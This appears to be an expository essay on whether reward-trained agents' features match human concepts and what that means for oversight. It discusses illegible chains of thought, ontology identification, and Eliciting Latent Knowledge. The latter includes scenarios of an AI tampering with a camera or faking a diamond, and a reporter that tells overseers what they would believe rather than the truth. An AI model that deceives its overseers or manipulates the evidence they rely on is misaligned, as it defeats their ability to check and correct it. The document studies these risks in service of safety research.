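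Three experts found 85% of the grouped hypotheses helpful, compared with 63% of those based on single features and 90% of those that a language model had produced by summarising the games. Yan and colleagues then tested whether a hypothesis helped a judge tell an early passage from a late one. When the judges were language models, 90% of the grouped hypotheses significantly improved their performance, but only 21% of those from summaries did, although the experts had found these helpful most often.

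People benefited less consistently. In a study with 32 participants and 18 hypotheses, a hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. Another, about switching into foreign languages, lowered it by 28 points, even though it had raised the language models' accuracy by 34. Several of the passages contained no foreign language, so the hypothesis may have led people to look for something that wasn't there. As with the image features that people described confidently but predicted poorly, the plausibility of a description was a poor guide to its usefulness.

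The researchers also added ten hypotheses to the prompt of an untrained copy of the model playing France. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They describe ten games in each condition and report t = 2.91, with p = 0.006. The spreads they report give that t value only if each condition had twenty games. With ten, t would be about 2.1, just short of the usual threshold for significance. They also didn't compare the hypotheses with ten pieces of ordinary strategic advice, so the gain may not depend on the features.

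One finding resembles an accidental transfer test. The agent earned a small reward for each message it sent and learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, although these earned no reward. It may have learned to treat messages and diary entries as the same kind of thing, or it may have become more repetitive in general. Rewarding messages but penalising diary entries would show whether it could learn to distinguish them.

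### When written reasoning becomes hard to read

A reasoning model's written thinking is output, not a direct view of its concepts. A model can write clear English while its activations contain features nobody can name, or write nonsense while representing apples much as people do. Illegible writing is therefore separate from evidence about the model's features, and mainly indicates whether people can follow the model by reading what it writes.

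*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, released around the beginning of 2025, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave a clear answer. Claude models were more legible. Harder questions led to less legible reasoning. Cutting the reasoning off when it crossed a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggests the strange passages help. But the cutoff also shortens the reasoning, which could itself lower accuracy, so a fairer test would replace those passages with the same amount of neutral text.

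Reward could plausibly make a model's reasoning less legible, because if only the final answer is rewarded, training does not favor readable working. Among models trained the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, but that is a difference in size, not in the amount of reward training. R1-Zero and Claude differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the cause.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports a worry among researchers that changes in training or further scaling could make written reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. In separate work, OpenAI found that reward training reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's ability to control its written reasoning by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI associates low control with easier monitoring, since a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily disguise it. But a model could lose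 this control and still write clearly, so it remains open whether more reward training makes reasoning less legible. Researchers could test this by scoring the legibility of checkpoints from a single training run. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) provides one possible score, based on whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning.

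### What carries over from game agents

A language model can tell an unripe apple from an unripe tomato before it is trained on the fruit task, and nothing in the reward trains it to forget the difference. Calculating which distinctions a reward requires is therefore more useful for predicting which existing features will gain influence over the model's actions than for predicting which features it will have. The link between varied training and readable features in CoinRun is also a poor guide, because a language model can already have readable features before it is trained on even the narrowest task.

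The problem of proxies carries over to language models. Like the keys-and-chests agent, a language model can make the intended distinction and still pursue something else. It may have a good concept of a correct answer but learn mainly to put its answers inside the right marker. A concept may therefore survive reward training but lose its influence on what the model does. Even if a probe still detects the concept after training, researchers need to test again whether the model uses it.

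Interventions carry the same risk as before. When Du, Tang and colleagues doubled the strength at which their edit worked best, accuracy fell to almost zero. A language model's grouping of states can also change with the wording of a prompt, as it did for the labyrinth, so a comparison before and after training should use the same prompts for both models and several wordings of each prompt.

Most of the before-and-after evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, often trained on mathematics. AlphaZero's long training on reward produced strategies that grandmasters find unnatural, though it started without human games. A language model with much longer reward training, on tasks that people have written little about, might also move further from human concepts. The small model's mathematics improved with an extra 2,000 steps, so the first 600 steps may not show everything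 reward can do.

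## Deciding what a mismatch means for oversight

A mismatch between an agent's features and human concepts matters to an overseer, meaning a person who has to check and correct the agent, because people state what they want in human categories. For example, an alarm that reads the agent's activations and sounds when the agent is near a buzzsaw can't work unless something in those activations corresponds to buzzsaws. Someone who only wants CoinRun levels finished doesn't need the agent to have a feature for coins, as long as it finishes the levels.

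### Goals stated in categories that a model lacks

The problem is older than deep reinforcement learning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to the states of its own model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of categories a person or system uses to describe the world. For example, an agent that has learned classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model, that model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

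His remedy is to translate the goal. Let U(s) be the value of state s in the old model, and φ(s | s′) the probability that state s′ in the new model corresponds to s. The value of the new state is then

U′(s′) = Σ_s φ(s | s′) U(s)

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the opposite direction, and chooses the two maps so that either model can stand in for the other, which is a loosened form of bisimulation. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate that result back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar observations.

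He tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten computer searches, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one, and the middle cell of the new corridor corresponded about equally to the two middle cells of the old one. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, which matches intuition.

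The result would have been less clear if the agent's goal had been to stand in the third cell from the left. The same map gives the new third cell a value of about 0.5 and the new fourth cell a value of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. It would still be next to the right-hand end but no longer third from the left. The designer could have meant either position, and the two models don't contain the information needed to tell which.

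Soares and Fallenstein (2014) named the general problem "ontology identification" in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Given goals stated in one ontology and a model of the world, the problem is to find the goals' categories in the model and to determine which kinds of model make this possible. They imagine scoring a system by how much diamond exists after it has acted, with diamond defined as a particular arrangement of atoms. If the system's model is an arbitrary program that predicts observations well, nobody knows which parts of the program represent atoms. They expect atoms to be even harder to find in a program that models quantum physics.

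Allowing only models made of indivisible atoms might not avoid this. In an example from the Alignment Forum article *ontology identification*, an agent restricted in this way meets evidence of nuclear physics. The simplest explanation available to it is a universe of indivisible atoms containing a giant computer that simulates nuclear physics, so it tries to make diamonds in that imagined outer universe and ignores the real one. The example is deliberately unrealistic, but the article adds that an agent would probably face the problem long before it discovered new physics, as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds. This earlier form of the problem is the relevant one for reward-trained agents, because a network's features change throughout training.

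Some mismatches are much harder to handle than others. The 2016 University of Tartu thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* treats ontology identification as a family of problems that need different methods. One group concerns granularity, as when four cells become five, and these problems seem more manageable than a new model that has no atoms at all.

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, described how human concepts can contribute to a mismatch. People mostly care about things they infer and don't observe directly. For example, they want a stranger to be happy, not just to look happy. But a person's model of the world can contain things that don't exist. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts, there is nothing in the world for an AI to improve. An AI that adopts the person's model will share its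 errors, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person cares about.

Wentworth gives the example of an AI that learns only from people's reactions. It shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if a picture shows a mass grave, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people mind mass killings only when they are in the news.

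### A reporter that translates and a reporter that imitates people

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a problem about training a network. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond. One network, the predictor, receives a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what the camera will show. People then choose plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow have computed that this will happen, although nobody could tell from the video.

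The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second part that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on scenes they are sure they understand and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human categories. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator ignores most of the internal state and works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

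| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly carries it off | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Yes | Yes |

Training data with only scenes like the top two can't distinguish the reporters, because both answer every question correctly. Adding scenes like the last one favors the simulator, because the label is wrong. If people were fooled in 10 of 1,000 scenes, the simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990. Even if people labeled every scene correctly, the two would tie, and which one the network learned would depend on which was easier to learn.

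The vault's operator, who knows about tampering that an onlooker would miss, could write the labels instead. But a simulator could then imitate an ideal onlooker who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would still fail to report tampering that relied on a fact about transistors that no human understands. AI assistants could teach the operator more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training may produce knowledge faster than anyone, even with AI help, can explain it.

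"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects any method for which it can describe one plausible failure, because its goal is to find methods that will still work for systems far more capable than people. Its counterexamples therefore show that a network could learn the human simulator, which gives the answers a person would believe, but they don't show that networks usually do. The problem is also milder for most of the agents in earlier sections. A game's memory records where the ball is even when the screen doesn't show it, so an experimenter can label scenes that would fool a player and check which reporter the network has learned.

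### What an overseer can do with each finding

Tests may show that an agent has the concept "buzzsaw", draws its boundaries as people do and uses it to choose actions. An overseer can then set an alarm on the feature, predict how the agent will behave near buzzsaws and try to change that behaviour by editing the feature, although the edit may only partly work, as in CoinRun. The overseer also needs to know how the agent uses the concept. The keys-and-chests agent, for example, could tell keys from chests and acted on the difference, but it collected far more keys than it needed. Further training may change any of this, so the overseer has to repeat the tests afterwards.

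If the concept is present but the agent doesn't use it, an alarm can still work. A program could stop the agent whenever a probe detects a buzzsaw, even if the agent would have run straight into it. The alarm would need regular checks, because training doesn't reward keeping a feature the agent doesn't use. Using the feature to predict or change the agent's behavior would fail, because the feature doesn't affect what the agent does. The best response is probably to change the training so that using the concept earns more reward, for example by moving the coin in some CoinRun levels. This may be easier if the network already has the concept, though nobody has directly compared networks that have it with networks that don't.

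A feature that the agent uses, but with different boundaries, is more dangerous because it can pass most tests. Suppose a feature agrees with a human concept on 99% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones. If a share u of all cases is unusual, the overall agreement is

(1 − u) × 0.99 + u × 0.60

If 1% of cases are unusual, overall agreement is 98.6%, which most people would call a success. But an agent's actions affect which situations it encounters. If its own choices make half the cases unusual, agreement drops to 79.5%, although the feature hasn't changed. The error rate rises about fifteenfold, from 1.4% to 20.5%, and nearly all the errors now occur in unusual cases.

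Random sampling is a poor way to discover this in advance. Estimating the 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 unusual cases. If 1% of cases are unusual, an overseer would have to check about 37,000 random ones to find that many. Constructing unusual cases on purpose, as in a transfer test, takes much less work. The overseer should also measure agreement on the situations the agent itself reaches, and measure it again when the policy changes. Where agreement is low, the agent can hand the decision to a person or train on more cases of that kind.

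If the agent uses a feature with no human counterpart, an overseer can still measure when the feature is active and what happens when it is changed. That may be enough to find out that the feature leads to accidents and to remove it. But the overseer can't tell from the activations alone whether the feature is responding correctly, because there is no human judgement to compare it with. A neutral label such as "feature 212" is safer than a guessed name until that name has passed a test on new cases.

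### When two models' variables translate

It would help to know in advance which human concepts can be found in an agent. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about this for two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. The models may use quite different hidden variables, called latents, to explain their observations. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

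The theorem concerns two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and has these conditions:

- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each reasoner's latent Λ explains everything the two parts have in common, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to determine Alice's latent, so that H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits.

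A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an example. We can estimate the temperature from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion by examining those in a distant one.

The proof idea is that if Bob's latent explains everything X₁ and X₂ share, and Alice's latent can be worked out from either of them, then her latent is part of what they share, so Bob's must determine it. This redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, nothing remains for X₁ and X₂ to share. Alice's latent would then be a function of Bob's only if it were a function of X₁ alone. The same argument applies to X₂.

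The result still holds approximately if the conditions hold approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority side. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

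An overseer can recover a human concept from an agent's variables if the concept can be worked out from either part of the scene and the agent's variables together explain what the parts share. The human concept doesn't have to explain everything the parts share, so half of the conditions on Alice's latent are enough.

Trained agents may not meet even these conditions. Agreement requires the agent to make predictions, but reward-trained networks like the CoinRun agent output only actions and values. A theorem by Richens and colleagues guarantees a predictive model only in agents that can achieve many multi-step goals. Even these agents can be badly wrong about rare events, where boundaries are most likely to differ.

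It is also doubtful that the agent's variables satisfy mediation, which the theorem requires. In CoinRun, either the top or bottom half of a coin shows that a coin is there, so the human concept is redundant in the theorem's sense. To satisfy mediation, the agent's variables would have to explain why the two halves appear together. The reward doesn't require this, so the network can respond to the top half alone.

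The choice of X₁ and X₂ matters too. Suppose X₁ is the coin and X₂ is the long wall beside it. In ordinary training levels, both always appear at the end of the level, so seeing either one is enough to know that the end is in view. Once we know where the end is, seeing one adds little information about the other. The natural latent is "end of the level", which is close to what these agents seem to have learned. A person who thinks a coin could lie anywhere would make different predictions from the agents, so the agreement condition fails, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a separate concept of a coin.

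Wentworth and Lorell's paper is mathematical and doesn't test the conditions on trained networks. One could start by hiding each half of the coin in turn to see whether either half alone activates the coin feature. To check mediation, one could test whether the top half still helps predict the bottom half once the agent's activations are known. If both checks succeed across varied levels, the theorem gives good reason to expect a translation, though it doesn't provide a way to find one or guarantee that it will be simple.

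Redundancy also fails in the case that worried Christiano and colleagues most. If a fake diamond looks perfect, no part of the camera's view determines whether the diamond is real.

Other theoretical work addresses the same question by studying whole models instead of single latents. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) looks for a minimal model of an environment's dynamics that different agents' world models might share, and its results are encouraging for convergence. But a shared structure may still need translating. *SEMASIA* (2026), a large collection of networks' internal representations, notes that their geometry is often similar across networks, but that chance differences such as the starting weights prevent direct comparison.

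### Whether small differences in boundaries matter

People often work together despite having slightly different concepts. Two gardeners may disagree about whether a large shrub is a tree and still plan a garden together. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have sorted out most of the possible meanings before they hear it. They take this, along with the human-like structure found in neural networks, as evidence that shared concepts are the normal outcome. On this hopeful view, an overseer mainly needs to find the right feature in the agent, and small differences in borderline cases will do little harm.

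The opposing view is that optimisation can turn small differences into large ones. Suppose an agent looks for plans that a safety feature accepts, and the feature wrongly accepts 40% of unusual unsafe plans. If the errors are independent, an agent that considers five such plans has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of finding at least one that the feature accepts. If unsafe plans also tend to earn more reward, the agent will tend to choose the ones that are accepted. Two gardeners who disagree about where shrubs end and trees begin don't have this problem, because neither is searching for shrubs that the other will mistake for trees.

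KataGo's weakness with rings shows that this can happen in practice. The difference had hardly mattered in years of normal play, but it decided nearly every game once researchers trained an opponent to look for weaknesses.

Oversight may need agreement only on clear cases. Christiano and colleagues count a reporter as failing only if it gives a plainly wrong answer to a simple question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and they argue that avoiding such errors may be enough to use AI safely. An overseer could reject every plan whose status is unclear, though this would rule out some good plans. But the agent or the overseer can fail to recognise which cases are unclear. For example, KataGo usually estimated that it was very likely to win until shortly before it lost the ring.

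The danger also seems to depend on how the overseer uses the feature. If the feature only sounds an alarm, and the alarm never affects the reward, training doesn't directly favour plans that avoid setting it off. But if the developers discard every version of an agent that sets off the alarm, they may still end up keeping one that the alarm fails to detect.

Some boundaries can't be settled by facts about the agent or the world. Once an agent that makes diamonds learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We can know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee. A discussion on the Alignment Forum, *Implications of automated ontology identification*, asks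 how a limited set of answers to factual questions could fix such a boundary, since the answers contain no information about our values. One participant replies that the information comes from assuming that a true boundary exists. That assumption may work for "diamond in the room", but it is hard to accept for "person".

The researcher Stuart Armstrong takes the problem more seriously than those who hold the hopeful view. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he calls extending concepts to new situations the very centre of AI alignment. He reasons that an AI becomes more capable partly by changing its model of the world, and that each change can leave its goals unclear.

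The KataGo example makes it hard to dismiss boundary differences when something is searching for them. The hopeful view is more plausible for an agent that meets ordinary cases and can pass odd ones to a person. An agent that learns from reward searches for whatever the reward measures, so the greatest risk comes from using a feature with uncertain boundaries in the reward.

### What the remedies cost

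One remedy is to make the agent use human concepts from the start. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with teams of robots playing tag. One team tries to reach a goal and the other defends it. The researchers trained only the defenders, using a multi-agent version of PPO, while the attackers followed fixed strategies.

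The defenders' network had to predict five concepts before it chose an action: whether an opponent was within range, which opponent to pursue, the other team's strategy, and each opponent's position and direction. During training, a program supplied the right answers, and the network paid a penalty for errors. In the strict version, the actions depended only on these concepts. A looser version predicted just the range, target and strategy, and had an extra channel for other information. The defenders won the following shares of games:

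| Game | No concepts | Looser version | Strict version | Strict version, concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2, simulated | 19% | 51% | 83% | 84% |
| 3 against 3, simulated | 16% | 55% | 74% | 80% |
| 5 against 5, simulated | 31% | 32% | 78% | 86% |
| 2 against 2, real robots | 35% | 10% | 25% | 95% |

The last column shows results when a program replaced every wrong concept with the right value at each step. With real robots, which move differently from simulated ones, this raised the strict version's share of wins from 25% to 95%. The network had evidently learned what to do with the concepts but often failed to recognise them in the new setting. An overseer couldn't have made this repair without knowing where the concepts were in the network. The looser version's share of wins fell from 10% to zero. The program could correct that version's three concepts but not the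 contents of its extra channel.

The agents did use the concepts. Setting "within range" to true made the defenders much more likely to tag, and changing the predicted strategy made them move to the corresponding side.

These results depend on someone knowing the right concepts in advance, though. When the researchers left out position and direction, the strict version won only 23% of simulated two-against-two games. Partial corrections can also do harm. With real robots, correcting everything except the strategy did worse (60%) than correcting only position and direction (80%). A program with exact measurements supplied the corrections, and a person could hardly do that at every step.

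The comparison with the agents that had no concepts is also weaker than it looks, because those agents never received the extra labels, and with real robots they mostly drove in circles while trying to tag. All the agents received lists of positions and speeds instead of images, so the study doesn't show whether the method would work with images. Each policy played only 20 games with real robots, which is too few to conclude much from the difference between 35% and 25%. In later work on Pong, agents trained on named concepts still relied on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, so supplying a concept doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it as intended.

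Learning a translation leaves the agent unchanged, so it loses no performance. The agent's activations often need to be transformed mathematically first. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network whose computation matches a simple algorithm only after researchers apply a reversible linear transformation to its activations, because networks spread information over shared units. But a more powerful translator is also better able to compute the answer itself, the same problem that led McGrath and colleagues to use simple probes.

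Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties that might favour the direct translator over the human simulator. Penalising complexity should help at first, because a simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only rules for converting one set of categories into another. However, those rules may become longer as the agent's model grows, until the simulator is simpler. Penalising computation has a similar problem.

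The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could pass this test by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find believable. None of these counterexamples comes from a trained network, so the penalties are still worth trying in games, where the experimenter knows the truth.

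People could instead learn the agent's concepts. They would then be working with the concepts the agent actually uses, but learning them takes a great deal of effort. Even world-class chess players solved fewer than half of the new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's concepts. Christiano and colleagues also consider having people adopt whichever model predicts best, but warn that such a model might not include concepts like "diamond" or "robber". People would then have excellent predictions but no way to ask about what they care about. They do expect understanding a finished model to be faster than discovering it from scratch, because people can inspect how it makes its predictions.

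The remaining option is to judge the agent by what it does and ignore its features. This is easy in CoinRun because the game records whether the agent got the coin. It works less well if the agent can influence the evidence. De Blanc objects to defining an agent's goals by its observations because a reward signal is only a proxy for changes in the world, and the agent may seek to manipulate it. More cameras in the vault would make tampering harder to hide, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI can find ways around them.

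An overseer also can't learn much from outcomes about situations that haven't come up yet. KataGo's results in ordinary games gave people no reason to suspect its weakness with rings, so an overseer would have had to set up ring positions to find it.
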